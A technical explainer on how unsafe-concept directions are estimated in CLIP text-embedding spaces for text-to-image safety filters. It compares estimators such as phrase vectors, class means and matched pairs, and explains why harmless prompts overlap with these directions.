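# Unsafe concept directions in text embedding spaces, and why ordinary prompts overlap with them

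## How a text encoder turns a prompt into vectors that steer an image

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Its text encoder, a neural network, turns the prompt into vectors (lists of numbers) that guide an image generator as it builds the picture. Some prompts ask for pictures that the model's operator does not want to provide, so one family of safeguards changes the vectors before they reach the generator. Researchers estimate a direction in the vector space that corresponds to an unwanted concept, such as nudity, and remove that direction from every prompt's vectors.

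The vectors of harmless prompts also have a component along such a direction. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a filter deletes "nudity" from the vectors of "a marble statue on a beach". The prompt does not ask for nudity, but its vectors point partly in the nudity direction, so the deletion shifts them and may change the statue in the picture. *Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) includes both words in tests on vectors. It lists "beach" as a general harmless term and "statue" as a safety-adjacent one, meaning an allowed term that lies near unsafe ones, in this case because statues are linked with historical conflict.

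### From a sentence to 77 vectors

Much of this research uses Stable Diffusion v1.4, an openly available model from 2022. Its text encoder is the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks from OpenAI. CompVis' model card for an earlier release in the series, *stable diffusion v1 1*, describes the encoder as fixed and pretrained, so nobody adjusted it for making pictures.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images with their accompanying text in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. One network turned each image into a vector, and another did the same for each text. Training raised the similarity of matching pairs and lowered that of mismatched ones. Closeness in CLIP's space therefore reflects which texts and images appear together on the web, and the training objective does not separate allowed content from forbidden content.

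A tokeniser first cuts the lower-cased prompt into tokens, each a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of 49,152 entries. If every word stays whole, "a marble statue on a beach" makes six tokens. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) describes the next step, which adds a start token in front, an end token behind, and padding to reach a fixed length of 77. The statue prompt then has one start token, six word tokens, one end token and 69 padding tokens. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the padding is the end token repeated.

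The encoder then looks up a stored vector for each token in a table, as Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) describe in *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. At this point "statue" has the same vector in every prompt, apart from a marker of its position. Each encoder layer then adds context through self-attention, which updates the vector at every position with a weighted mix of information from that position and the ones before it. The final layer outputs one token embedding of 768 numbers for each position, so the whole prompt becomes a table of 77 by 768.

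Because of this mixing, a token's vector also carries the meaning of other words. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the vector for "beach", the last word, can take in "marble" and "statue", while the vector for "marble", which comes before both nouns, takes in neither. Radford and colleagues made attention run one way to keep the option of starting from a pretrained language model, which works left to right. *ReFACT* (2023) points out that, among the prompt's own tokens, only the end token can gather information from all the others. The padding tokens come after it, and Yu and colleagues note that nothing in the encoder stops them from taking in the prompt's content.

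A word's information therefore spreads beyond its own position in the table. Blanking out the vector for "nude" after encoding still leaves traces of the word in every vector after it. Yu and colleagues blanked out single word vectors and found that the image kept its overall content.

### From 77 vectors to a picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). An autoencoder compresses images into a smaller grid of numbers called the latent, and the generator works on this grid instead of pixels. Generation starts from random noise. At each step, a network called the denoiser predicts the noise in the current latent, and the sampling procedure removes part of it. After perhaps 50 steps, a decoder turns the latent into an image.

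The prompt comes in through layers of the denoiser called cross-attention. For each location in the grid the layer computes a query, a vector that depends on what is forming there. From each token embedding it computes a key and a value. The match between query and key sets how much a token counts at that location, and the location receives the correspondingly weighted sum of the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

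Q holds the queries, K the keys and V the values, while d is the length of a query. The softmax function turns the matching scores into positive weights that add up to one. Keys and values are both learned linear maps of the token embeddings, so the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the layer's output as a linear combination of projected text embeddings. Editing one token embedding therefore changes both the token's value, which is what it contributes, and its key, which helps determine where and how strongly it contributes. Changing the key also shifts weight onto or away from every other token.

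Yi, Li and colleagues (2024, *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*) found that in Stable Diffusion v1.5 the start token receives more than 0.9 of the attention weight on average, even though it holds no information about the prompt because no word precedes it. They conclude that it mainly regulates how much weight is left for the other tokens. They also found that the overall shapes in a picture settle in the early steps, that the text has most of its influence in those steps, and that the denoiser fills in later detail largely from the image itself.

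Most systems add classifier-free guidance. The denoiser predicts the noise once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the sampler combines the two as ε(empty) + w · (ε(prompt) − ε(empty)), where ε is a noise prediction and w is the guidance scale. A scale above 1 amplifies the prompt's effect, including the effect of any change a safety edit has made to the prompt's vectors.

### The pooled embedding and the token embeddings

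CLIP's training compared only one of the text encoder's output vectors with the image. Radford and colleagues took the vector at the end token, normalised it and applied a linear projection. The result, called the pooled embedding, served as a summary of the whole text. In the encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4, it also has 768 numbers. A single vector per prompt is easy to compare and average, and most measurements of concept directions use the pooled embedding, including the main geometric tests of Park and colleagues.

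The developers' README, mirrored on GitLink, says the v1.4 generator is conditioned on the non-pooled text embeddings, the full table of 77 vectors. That table includes the end token's vector as it is before the projection. *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) describes the projection as a matrix multiplication, which can change a vector's direction as well as its length. A direction measured on pooled embeddings therefore may not be the right one to delete from token embeddings, even though both have 768 coordinates.

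*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which describes a safeguard that edits token embeddings, uses "pooled" more loosely, for an average over a prompt's tokens with one token left out. This average is a different vector from CLIP's end-token summary, so overlaps measured on one may not hold for the other.

Researchers disagree about how much of the image depends on the end token. Yi and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of prompts and combined the words of one with the end-token vector of the other. The images tended to follow the prompt that supplied the end token, especially in the shapes of objects. *Padding Tone* (2025) reports CLIP scores, which measure how well an image matches its prompt, for images made from the end token alone. These images scored 0.30 in Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), against 0.34 with the full text, and 0.31 against 0.33 in Stable Diffusion 2. CLIP scores are coarse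 and rely on the same end-token summary being tested, so they probably overstate how well the end token works alone.

Kim and No tested 458 prompts that make v1.4 reproduce a training image. When they set all the word vectors to zero, the new images still resembled the originals, scoring 0.42 on a copy-detection measure where they count anything above 0.5 as a reproduction. When they kept the word vectors and zeroed the end token and padding, the score fell to 0.04. Yu and colleagues report nearly the reverse, that blocking the word vectors changes the image a great deal and blocking an equal number of padding vectors hardly changes it.

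The two results may conflict less than they seem to. A short prompt has about seventy padding vectors that roughly repeat the end token, so blocking a handful leaves dozens in place, whereas Kim and No removed all of them. Memorised prompts are also an unusual sample, and an ordinary request for a statue may not behave the same way. *STEDiff* (2026) found that the padding vectors drift away from the end token's vector at later positions, and faster for complicated prompts. A safety filter that edits only the word vectors can leave much of the prompt's meaning untouched.

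Other generators use other encoders. Stable Diffusion 2.1 switched to OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, and Kim and No note that its padding no longer repeats the end token. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) added a second text encoder, which gave cross-attention a larger context. Park and colleagues identify one of its encoders as the larger OpenCLIP model ViT-bigG/14. *CoCoNO* (2024) lists T5, a text-to-text language model, and CLIP as typical choices for latent diffusion. Each encoder has its own embedding space, so a direction from one has no meaning in another. When Park and colleagues moved their safeguard to newer generators, they re-encoded their example phrases with each generator's own encoder.

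### Cosine, projection and notation

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. A vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself. Dividing the dot product of two vectors by both their lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. This cosine is the overlap between an embedding and a concept direction.

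Three coordinates can stand in for 768. Let a harmless prompt have the embedding e = (−1, 2, 2), whose length is 3, and let the unsafe direction be v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), whose length is 1. Then:

- The dot product e · v is −0.6 + 1.6 + 0 = 1, and the overlap is 1/3.
- The projection of e onto v is (e · v)v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). This is the part of e that lies along v.
- The remainder is e − (e · v)v = (−1.6, 1.2, 2), which stands at right angles to v. Replacing e by this remainder is orthogonal removal.

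An overlap of 1/3 would be large in practice, because the cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√768, or 0.036.

One direction may not be enough to describe everything unsafe, so several can be used together, and these span a subspace. If the directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the projection onto the subspace is the sum of the projections onto each direction. Adding a second direction (0, 0, 1) to the example gives the projection (0.6, 0.8, 2). This raises the share of e's squared length that lies in the subspace from 1/9 to 5/9. Park and colleagues use this share as their measure of coverage. Unsafe phrases rarely give directions at right angles, and adding up their projections would count shared parts twice. Yoon and colleagues place the embeddings of unsafe phrases side by side as the columns of a matrix C and use the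 projection matrix C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ, which corrects for this double counting.

Four symbols keep the same meaning from here on:

- e is a prompt's embedding, pooled unless the text specifies token embeddings.
- v is the unsafe concept direction, a vector of length 1.
- c is the cosine between a harmless concept and v.
- s is the strength with which the unsafe concept is present in a prompt.

Suppose a harmless concept has direction h, also of length 1, and adding the unsafe concept to a prompt moves its embedding along v, so that e = h + sv. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar decomposition, with a concept's strength times its vector, plus a part for the other objects in the prompt, plus unexplained variation. (It calls the strength α and uses s for the guidance scale, which is w here.) Real encoders may not add meanings this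 neatly. In this simple model, the embedding's dot product with v is e · v = h · v + s = c + s. If c is 1/3 and s is 1/2, a filter measures only the total, 5/6, which isn't enough to work out how much came from the harmless concept. Orthogonal removal subtracts the entire component along v, including the harmless concept's 1/3.

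## What a concept direction is and how one is estimated

A filter needs the vector v to delete a concept from a prompt's embedding. Researchers compute v from example prompts, assuming that adding the concept to any prompt shifts its embedding by roughly the same vector. For example, changing "a woman on a beach" to "a nude woman on a beach" should have roughly the same effect on the embedding as changing "a man in an office" to "a nude man in an office".

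### The linear assumption

Write E(x) for the embedding of a prompt x, and E(x + k) for the embedding after someone adds the concept k to the prompt. The assumption is that

E(x + k) − E(x) = δ

with the same δ for every x. The concept direction v is δ divided by its length, and that length is the strength s in the model e = h + sv. A weaker version fixes the direction but lets the length vary from prompt to prompt. Orthogonal removal needs only the weaker version, because it never uses the length.

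In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) study phrases that combine one item from each of several lists, such as a colour (blue, red or green) and an object (bike or house). They call the phrases' embeddings decomposable if each one is a sum of one vector per item. They prove that this holds exactly when the difference between two embeddings does not depend on the items the phrases share, so "red bike" minus "blue bike" must equal "red house" minus "blue house". Most collections of vectors do not meet this condition, but weighted averages over the phrases give the nearest collection that does. Trager and colleagues report that CLIP's embeddings of composite phrases are often close to decomposable.

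The idea of a concept direction comes from older word vectors such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector. In the best-known example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, apply this arithmetic to CLIP's text encoder. CLIP encodes whole prompts and mixes information between words, so the arithmetic isn't guaranteed to work there. Trager and colleagues show that it requires the concepts being combined to be independent of one another once the image is known, under the probabilities that CLIP's similarity scores define. Colour and object may roughly meet this condition, but nudity and clothing probably don't, because when an image is unclear, learning that "nude" is correct makes "wearing a coat" less likely.

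CLIP scales pooled embeddings to length 1 before comparing texts with images, which also limits how exact a fixed shift can be. If e and e + δ both have length 1, expanding |e + δ|² = 1 gives e · δ = −|δ|²/2. Every prompt without the concept would then have the same, slightly negative overlap with v. So if harmless prompts overlap with v by different amounts, a fixed shift can only be an approximation for these scaled embeddings. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) also starts from vectors of length 1 and argues that no embedding space of this kind can be ideal.

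The assumption is still a working hypothesis. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) use the assumption to break image embeddings down into contributions from words. They don't try to rebuild each image embedding exactly, because text and image embeddings have different geometries.

Vector addition does not handle negation. Adding "no violence" to a prompt also adds the word "violence", and no single vector for "no" can cancel both the shift from "violence" here and the shift from "dogs" in "no dogs". *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "an exciting Halloween party, no violence", a prompt that can still produce violent content. Because this was observed in generated images, the fault could lie in the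 encoder, the generator or both.

Words with two senses cause a similar problem. Trager and colleagues give the example of "green house", which can mean a greenhouse, so "green" shifts the embedding differently there than in "green bike". In "nude lipstick", "nude" names a colour and should hardly move the embedding toward nudity. Context can also change the shift when a word's sense stays the same. For example, "bleeding" probably moves the embedding less toward violence in a prompt about a nosebleed than in one about a battle.

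### Six estimators on one example

Researchers can compute v in at least six ways, which can give quite different results. For example, an invented space might have three coordinates: nudity, the presence of a person, and a component that all prompts share. A prompt for a landscape has the embedding (0, 0, 5), one for a clothed person has (0, 2, 5), and one for a nude person has (1, 2, 5). The word "nudity" implies a person, so its embedding is also (1, 2, 5). The empty prompt has the embedding (0, 0, 5).

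The unsafe examples are all nude people, while the safe examples are half landscapes and half clothed people. Each matched pair contains one nude person and one clothed person. The correct direction is (1, 0, 0). In the table, μ_u and μ_s are the mean embeddings of the unsafe and safe examples. The results are shown before scaling to length 1.

| Estimator | Formula | Result | Cosine with the correct direction |
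|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe phrase | E(phrase) | (1, 2, 5) | 0.18 |
| Phrase minus empty prompt | E(phrase) − E(empty) | (1, 2, 0) | 0.45 |
| First singular vector | the unit vector u that maximises Σ(eᵢ · u)² over prompts naming the concept | along (1, 2, 5) | 0.18 |
| Difference of class means | μ_u − μ_s | (1, 1, 0) | 0.71 |
| Linear classifier | w, where w · e + b = 0 is the boundary with the widest margin | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 |
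| Matched pairs | the average of E(unsafeᵢ) − E(safeᵢ) | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 |

The choice of direction matters when a filter removes it from prompt embeddings. Orthogonal removal with the matched-pair direction leaves the clothed person's embedding, (0, 2, 5), unchanged. Removal with the class-mean direction changes it to (−1, 1, 5), which halves the person coordinate of a harmless prompt. This happens because the class means differ both in nudity and in how often a person appears, so subtracting one from the other gives a direction that mixes the two.

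### Starting from a phrase

The simplest way to estimate a concept direction v is to encode a word or phrase and use the resulting vector. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) does this with CLIP's end-token vector for the word "nudity", scaled to length 1. The method compares this vector with images as they are generated instead of removing it from prompts, so an error in the vector makes detection worse but doesn't directly change a harmless prompt.

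The embedding of a phrase includes its grammar, its other senses, the things it implies and the common component. Trager and colleagues point out that, in their sums, the vector "green" contributes to "green bike" differs from the embedding of "green" on its own and depends on which other colours are in the list. A concept's vector is always relative to some alternative, which for nudity could be clothing or a picture with no person in it.

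Xiong and colleagues use the empty prompt as the alternative and subtract its embedding from the phrase's embedding, which cancels whatever the two share. The resulting vector still includes everything that distinguishes the phrase from no text, which in the invented example means the person as well as the nudity. In their simplest version, they subtract this vector from a prompt's embedding only when the prompt contains the concept.

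The same problem appears in Xiong and colleagues' example of two birds, "gull" and "sparrow". Both vectors contain the general meaning of a bird, so removing the two concepts separately subtracts that meaning twice. They instead encode "gull, sparrow" as a single phrase and subtract the empty prompt once. This avoids the double subtraction, but the resulting vector still contains the bird meaning.

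### The first singular vector in SAFER

Using many prompts that name the concept can reduce the influence of any single phrase. In SAFER, the method of Chen and colleagues, ChatGPT writes varied prompts from templates such as "A painting of [object] inspired by the style of [artist]". The researchers encode the prompts, stack the embeddings into a matrix and take its first singular vector, which is the direction along which the embeddings have the largest total squared length. The full method replaces the concept's name with a token learned from a reference image.

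They justify this choice with the decomposition introduced earlier:

eᵢ = αᵢv + oᵢ + κᵢ

where α, o and κ stand for strength, object and unexplained variation. Suppose that o and κ average to zero and that α, o and κ are independent of one another. If M is the matrix with one embedding per row, then

E[MᵀM] / N = E[α²]vvᵀ + Σₒ + Σ_κ

where E[ ] here means an average over random prompts, N is the number of prompts, and Σₒ and Σ_κ are the covariances of the object and noise parts. Chen and colleagues set both covariance terms to zero because the objects are independent draws. Only vvᵀ would then be left, and the first singular vector would be v.

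That step does not follow. Independence makes the product of two different prompts' object parts average zero, but Σₒ averages each object part multiplied by itself. If two fair coins each show +1 or −1, their product averages zero, but the square of each is always 1. Σₒ is zero only if every object part is zero, and the objects were deliberately varied. If v is at right angles to the directions in which objects and noise vary, v comes first only when E[α²] exceeds their largest variance along any direction.

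The published derivation also mixes up two matrices. If each row of M is one prompt's embedding, MMᵀ compares pairs of prompts, and the left singular vectors that Chen and colleagues select have one entry per prompt instead of one per embedding coordinate. Code that stacks embeddings as columns would avoid this problem, so the error may be only in the notation.

Centring the embeddings causes a harder problem. Chen and colleagues assume that embeddings have a mean of zero "to simplify notation", but they apply this only to the object and noise parts. Centring real embeddings also subtracts the average of the concept part, αᵢv, which reduces the concept's contribution to the total from E[α²] to the variance of α. If every prompt names Van Gogh once, with about the same strength, that variance is close to zero. The first component then mostly reflects whatever varies most between the prompts,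 such as their objects.

SAFER's algorithm doesn't centre the embeddings, so their mean adds a large term that pulls the first singular vector toward the mean. This mean includes the concept, but also the average object, the wording of the templates and the common component.

Both cases appear in the invented example if each nude-person prompt gets a fourth coordinate for its scene, equal to +3 in half the prompts and −3 in the other half. Without centring, the mean (1, 2, 5, 0) contributes 30 to the average squared length and the scene contributes 9, so the first singular vector points along the mean and has a cosine of 0.18 with nudity. Centring removes the mean and leaves only the scene, so the first singular vector becomes (0, 0, 0, 1), which has a cosine of zero with nudity.

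Chen and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence for their direction. The first singular component explains far more of the embeddings than the second, both for Monet's style and for airplanes. However, any collection of prompts with a large mean embedding would show this pattern, even if the prompts shared no concept. In a test on generated images, deleting the first component removed Van Gogh's style and kept the main object, while deleting the second did not remove the style.

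The image test is good evidence that the first component contains the style, but not that it contains only the style, because the mean of the Van Gogh prompts would also contain the style, with the objects largely averaged out. Running the same templates without the artist's name would help to show whether the component is the style alone or the mean of the prompts.

### Why a class mean is not a direction

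If SAFER's first component mostly follows the mean, it shows where prompts about the concept lie in the space, but a filter needs to know how an embedding changes when the concept appears. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines this difference in language model responses. It tests a detector that averages the embeddings of known safe responses and scores a new response by its cosine similarity to that average, the safe prototype.

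On average, safe responses score higher than unsafe ones by

(|μ_s|² − μ_u · μ_s) / |μ_s|

and nothing forces this gap to be positive. Suppose that the safe mean has length 0.6 and the unsafe mean points the same way. If the unsafe mean has length 0.5, safe responses score 0.1 higher on average, but if it has length 0.7, they score 0.1 lower. The safe examples are the same in both cases, so no number of them can settle which case holds. With the unscaled difference μ_s − μ_u as the scoring vector, the gap is |μ_s − μ_u|², which cannot be negative.

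Kadadekar tested the scores on three collections of responses, using four fixed encoders: two sentence encoders and two Qwen2.5 language models. People had labelled the responses in BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, and a jury of language models had labelled those in Aegis 2.0. From the first two collections, he used only prompts or pairs that had both safe and unsafe responses, so that the topic alone would not predict the label. The test sets held 1,868, 3,486 and 948 responses.

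The table gives the ROC-AUC, the probability that a random safe response scores higher than a random unsafe one. Guessing would give 0.5. The ranges cover the four encoders.

| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the safe mean | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Response length alone | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Difference of class means | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
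| Average of paired directions | 0.614–0.636 | 0.667–0.743 | too few pairs |
| Linear classifier | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

On Aegis 2.0, unsafe responses were more often than not more similar to the safe mean than safe responses were. The cosine between the safe and unsafe means ranged from 0.825 to 0.999, largely because embeddings share a common component. The embeddings still held usable information about safety, since every score that used both classes did better than chance.

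The reference class doesn't need labels. If a mixed collection contains a share π of unsafe responses and otherwise resembles the labelled data, subtracting its mean from the safe mean gives π(μ_s − μ_u), which has the same direction as the difference between the safe and unsafe means. But the signal weakens as π falls, and when unsafe responses made up 5% of the mixed collection, the ROC-AUC stayed within 0.063 of chance. Between 80 and 634 labelled unsafe responses recovered most of the benefit.

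The study tested text responses, not image prompts, and didn't use CLIP's encoder. Its geometric argument applies to any embeddings, but its results don't measure how badly a one-class direction performs on image prompts. Even the difference of means was a weak filter. On BeaverTails, with a threshold meant to let through 5% of unsafe responses, it accepted at most 9.5% of the safe ones. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) screens image prompts and also uses two reference classes, comparing each prompt with sets of benign and harmful concepts.

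### What the difference between two classes includes

The difference of class means is measured against a reference set of prompts, but it includes every average difference between the two sets. If the unsafe prompts mention people, night scenes or photography more often, v includes those differences too.

*No Safe Dose* (2026) tested this estimator on image generation and found that removing the estimated direction did not reduce the share of unsafe images. The direction was the difference between the mean embeddings of 400 unsafe and 400 safe prompts. Over 256 prompts with 16 random starts each, 16.8% of the images were unsafe with this direction removed, compared with 15.6% with nothing removed and 15.4% with a random direction removed. The difference in means may have missed the relevant part of the embeddings, or the generator may add unsafe content that depends little on the text.

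Class means also don't capture the shape of each class. *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows this with synthetic two-dimensional points. In one case, the unsafe points form a horizontal oval and the safe points form a vertical oval around the same centre, so the difference of means is about zero although the classes differ. In another, each class has several clusters, and a single shift scatters them.

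A linear classifier partly accounts for the shape of the classes. Its normal, w, is the vector perpendicular to the boundary between them. For linear discriminant analysis, one such classifier, w = Σ⁻¹(μ_u − μ_s), where Σ is the within-class covariance. This formula gives less weight to directions in which both classes vary a lot. In Kadadekar's tests, logistic regression, another linear classifier, ranked responses better than any other score.

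A direction that detects a concept well can be a poor one to delete. Suppose that nudity shifts embeddings by (1, 0), while some harmless property varies widely along (1, 1) in both classes. The difference of means is (1, 0). As the harmless variation grows, the discriminant's normal moves toward (1, −1), because the harmless variation has no component in that direction. Removing the component along (1, −1) from the nudity shift leaves (0.5, 0.5), so half of the nudity remains and part of the harmless property is added. Chrabąszcz and colleagues use this kind of boundary only to decide whether to edit, and compute the edit with a separate map.

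### Matched pairs

A direction from matched pairs is the average of the differences within pairs:

v ∝ (1/N) Σ [E(unsafeᵢ) − E(safeᵢ)]

The average difference across matched pairs equals the mean embedding of the unsafe prompts minus the mean embedding of the safe ones. Matching therefore changes only which prompts go into the calculation. In the linear model, the difference of class means is the concept's shift plus the difference between the two classes' average contexts. If each unsafe prompt has a safe counterpart with the same scene, people and style, the average contexts are equal and the second term is zero.

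This second term can be large. Kadadekar tried to predict whether a response was safe from the prompt alone. In the full collections, this reached a ROC-AUC of 0.679–0.731 on BeaverTails and 0.741–0.831 on PKU-SafeRLHF. With matched responses, it fell to 0.522–0.548 on BeaverTails and exactly 0.500 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Much of the apparent safety signal in an unmatched collection can therefore come from the topics people asked about.

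One pair of prompts is not enough to isolate a concept. In *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) subtracted the embedding of "a person" from that of "a person wearing clothes". Adding or subtracting the result changed nudity in the images, but also other attributes. They then learned a vector d by optimisation, adding it to the embedding of a base prompt and adjusting it until the denoiser's noise prediction matched one steered toward or away from the concept. Because d is fitted to the generator's behaviour, it may also include anything besides the concept that helps to match that target.

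Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, average each prompt's token embeddings into one vector, subtract one vector from the other in each pair, and average the differences over many pairs. In one example, the safe prompt asks for a film-like night scene of a man lying motionless on a city pavement, and the unsafe prompt puts "a bloodied corpse" in the same scene. The subtraction cancels the place, time and style of picture because both prompts share them.

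They drew 1,000 pairs in six categories from the SafeSteerDataset of Chrabąszcz and colleagues, who had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro write 100 pairs for each of 23 kinds of unsafe content, from hate symbols to theft. Chrabąszcz and colleagues then kept only pairs whose embeddings, from a separate Qwen model, had a cosine similarity above 0.7. Their paper reports 2,300 pairs both before and after this filter, so it is unclear how many the filter rejected.

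Two prompts with a high cosine are similar overall, but they may differ in more than the unsafe attribute. One pair in the dataset differs in little else. Both prompts describe "A spiderweb tattoo on a person's elbow", and the unsafe one adds a swastika in the centre. Another pairs a tourist posing in a replica pillory with a mob pelting a bleeding medieval peasant with rocks, so the person, the period and the size of the crowd also change. Averaging cancels such differences only if they vary from pair to pair. For example, if unsafe prompts usually have more people in them, the average direction will also reflect the number of people.

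Poppi and colleagues also compared directions on generated images, using 4,703 prompts from I2P, a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. They added each direction to the text encoder's output and measured the share of images that either of two detectors flagged as unsafe. On the generator Flux1-Schnell, the share fell from 30.7% to 8.5% with a direction from matched pairs, to 14.9% with the embedding of a phrase that listed the six category names, and to 28.1% with a random vector. The matched-pair direction also kept images of safe captions closer to their text than the phrase did. The similarity score was 0.319 without steering, 0.306 with the matched-pair direction and 0.296 with the phrase.

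The comparison is less clear for two other generators, Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo. The phrase's vector barely changed their similarity scores, so the vector may have been too short to have much effect. On Qwen-Image, a random vector cut the flagged share from 38.4% to 22.2% but also lowered similarity from 0.332 to 0.279, which suggests that damaging the pictures in general can look like a gain in safety. Park and colleagues also use matched pairs, but to choose where an edited embedding should go.

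## Why ordinary prompts overlap with an unsafe direction

Even a direction estimated from good matched pairs can overlap with prompts that don't contain the unsafe concept. In the simple model e · v = c + s, the term s is zero for these prompts, which leaves only c, the baseline overlap. This overlap has several causes, which need different remedies.

Let m be the average embedding of a large, varied collection of harmless prompts, and let r be whatever distinguishes one prompt from that average, so that e = m + r. Let v + u be the direction that a researcher actually estimates, where u is the error. For a harmless prompt,

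e · (v + u) = m · v + r · v + e · u

The term m · v comes from the common component and is the same for every prompt. The term r · v depends on what the prompt is about. Part of it reflects real connections in meaning, such as the one between bathing and nudity, and part reflects associations the encoder learned from web captions. The term e · u comes from the words used to make the estimate and would change with a different word list.

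### The component that all prompts share

Many text encoders spread their embeddings unevenly across directions. If the spread were even, the average embedding would be close to zero, and so would m · v. This unevenness is largely why the safe and unsafe means in Kadadekar's tests pointed in similar directions.

Suppose, for illustration, that the common component holds 60% of the squared length of every embedding, and that the remaining parts of different prompts are at right angles to it and to one another. Then "a bowl of soup" and "a red bicycle" have a cosine of 0.6, although they are unrelated. If a filter used the embedding of "nudity" as its direction, both prompts would have an overlap of 0.6 with that direction.

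Subtracting the mean of many prompts from every embedding removes this effect. Subtracting the embedding of the empty prompt may not remove it, because the empty prompt can lack something that all non-empty prompts share. In the illustration, the 60% could consist of 40% that the empty prompt also has and 20% that only non-empty prompts have.

| What is subtracted from both prompts | Cosine that remains |
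|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 |
| The mean of many prompts | 0 |
| An empty prompt that contains only the 40% part | 0.33 |
| An empty prompt of length 1, with the 40% part and a part of its own | 0.67 |

In the last row, subtracting the empty prompt's embedding makes unrelated prompts look more alike, because every difference now contains the negative of the empty prompt's own component. A researcher could find out which row is closest to a real encoder by comparing the empty prompt's embedding with the mean embedding of a large collection of prompts.

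Subtracting the same mean, m, can also test whether the common component causes the overlap. If it does, the subtraction should lower harmless prompts' dot products with v by the same amount and bring their average to zero. The collection used to compute m has to be varied, because a mean taken over portrait prompts would include the concept of people, and subtracting it would remove part of that concept along with the common component.

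Park and colleagues subtract the mean when they compare categories of unsafe terms, to study how meanings vary within and between categories. They keep the mean when they build a subspace for removal, because existing safeguards act on embeddings that still include it. The leading direction of such a subspace tends to align with the mean, as in SAFER, so the subspace probably contains much of the common component as well as unsafe meaning.

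### Overlaps measured with and without a concept

Xiong and colleagues measured overlaps in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4. Overlap is the cosine between a prompt's embedding and Δ, the vector they get by subtracting the empty prompt's embedding from a phrase's embedding.

They use the whole table of token embeddings instead of the pooled embedding. If "nude" is a single token, its table holds a start token, the word, an end token and 74 padding tokens. The start token's vector is the same in every prompt, so subtracting the empty prompt cancels it. Of the remaining 76 rows, 75 are end-token or padding vectors. This overlap therefore depends heavily on the information that spreads into the padding.

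For each concept, a program generated three groups of 100 prompts. The first group named the concept, as in "a wooden chair in studio photography". The second used a synonym, such as "seat". The third replaced the concept with something unrelated from a similar category, such as "lamp", and kept the scene and style comparable where possible.

Xiong and colleagues plotted the overlaps for "chair", "nude", "Van Gogh" and "red". For all four, prompts without the concept clustered at lower overlaps than prompts with it, and the synonyms mostly fell in the higher cluster. They describe the groups as clearly separated or overlapping only slightly. In the text, they report no means, spreads or error rates for the "nude" prompts, so the plot is evidence of a difference between the groups but doesn't establish a precise error rate. Even with no errors on 100 prompts, the true error rate could still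 be about 3%.

The harmless prompts in this test were also fairly easy ones, because they replaced "nude" with an unrelated concept. The test shows that the overlap changes with the concept, but not how large it is for harmless prompts closer to nudity, such as those about bathing, medical drawings or swimwear.

### Why a threshold can be negative

The thresholds that separate the two clusters are all negative. Xiong and colleagues use −0.06 for nudity, −0.12 for everyday objects, and −0.30, −0.28 and −0.06 for their other three settings. For objects, they also checked the images generated at different thresholds. Values between about −0.12 and −0.06 best balanced removing the object and keeping others.

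A negative threshold means that a prompt can contain nudity and still point slightly away from the nudity direction. This can happen when embeddings have a roughly fixed length and any added meaning takes up some of it. Take an invented space with coordinates for the common component, nudity and everything else:

- The empty prompt is (1, 0, 0).
- The word "nude" is (0.8, 0.6, 0), so the direction Δ is (−0.2, 0.6, 0).
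- A harmless prompt is (0.8, 0, 0.6), and its overlap with Δ is −0.25.
- A prompt with some nudity is (0.8, 0.3, 0.52), and its overlap is 0.03.

The harmless prompt contains no nudity, but its overlap with Δ isn't zero. Adding the word "nude" to an empty prompt reduces the common component from 1 to 0.8, so Δ points partly away from that component. Every ordinary prompt shares the common component and therefore has a negative overlap with Δ. Orthogonal removal would push the harmless prompt toward nudity, because subtracting a negative multiple of Δ increases the nudity coordinate.

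The real encoder may also produce negative overlaps for other reasons. Whatever the cause, zero is not necessarily the neutral value, which has to be measured separately for each direction. An overlap of −0.20 counts as a sign of the concept in the setting with a threshold of −0.30, but it is well below the threshold in the nudity setting.

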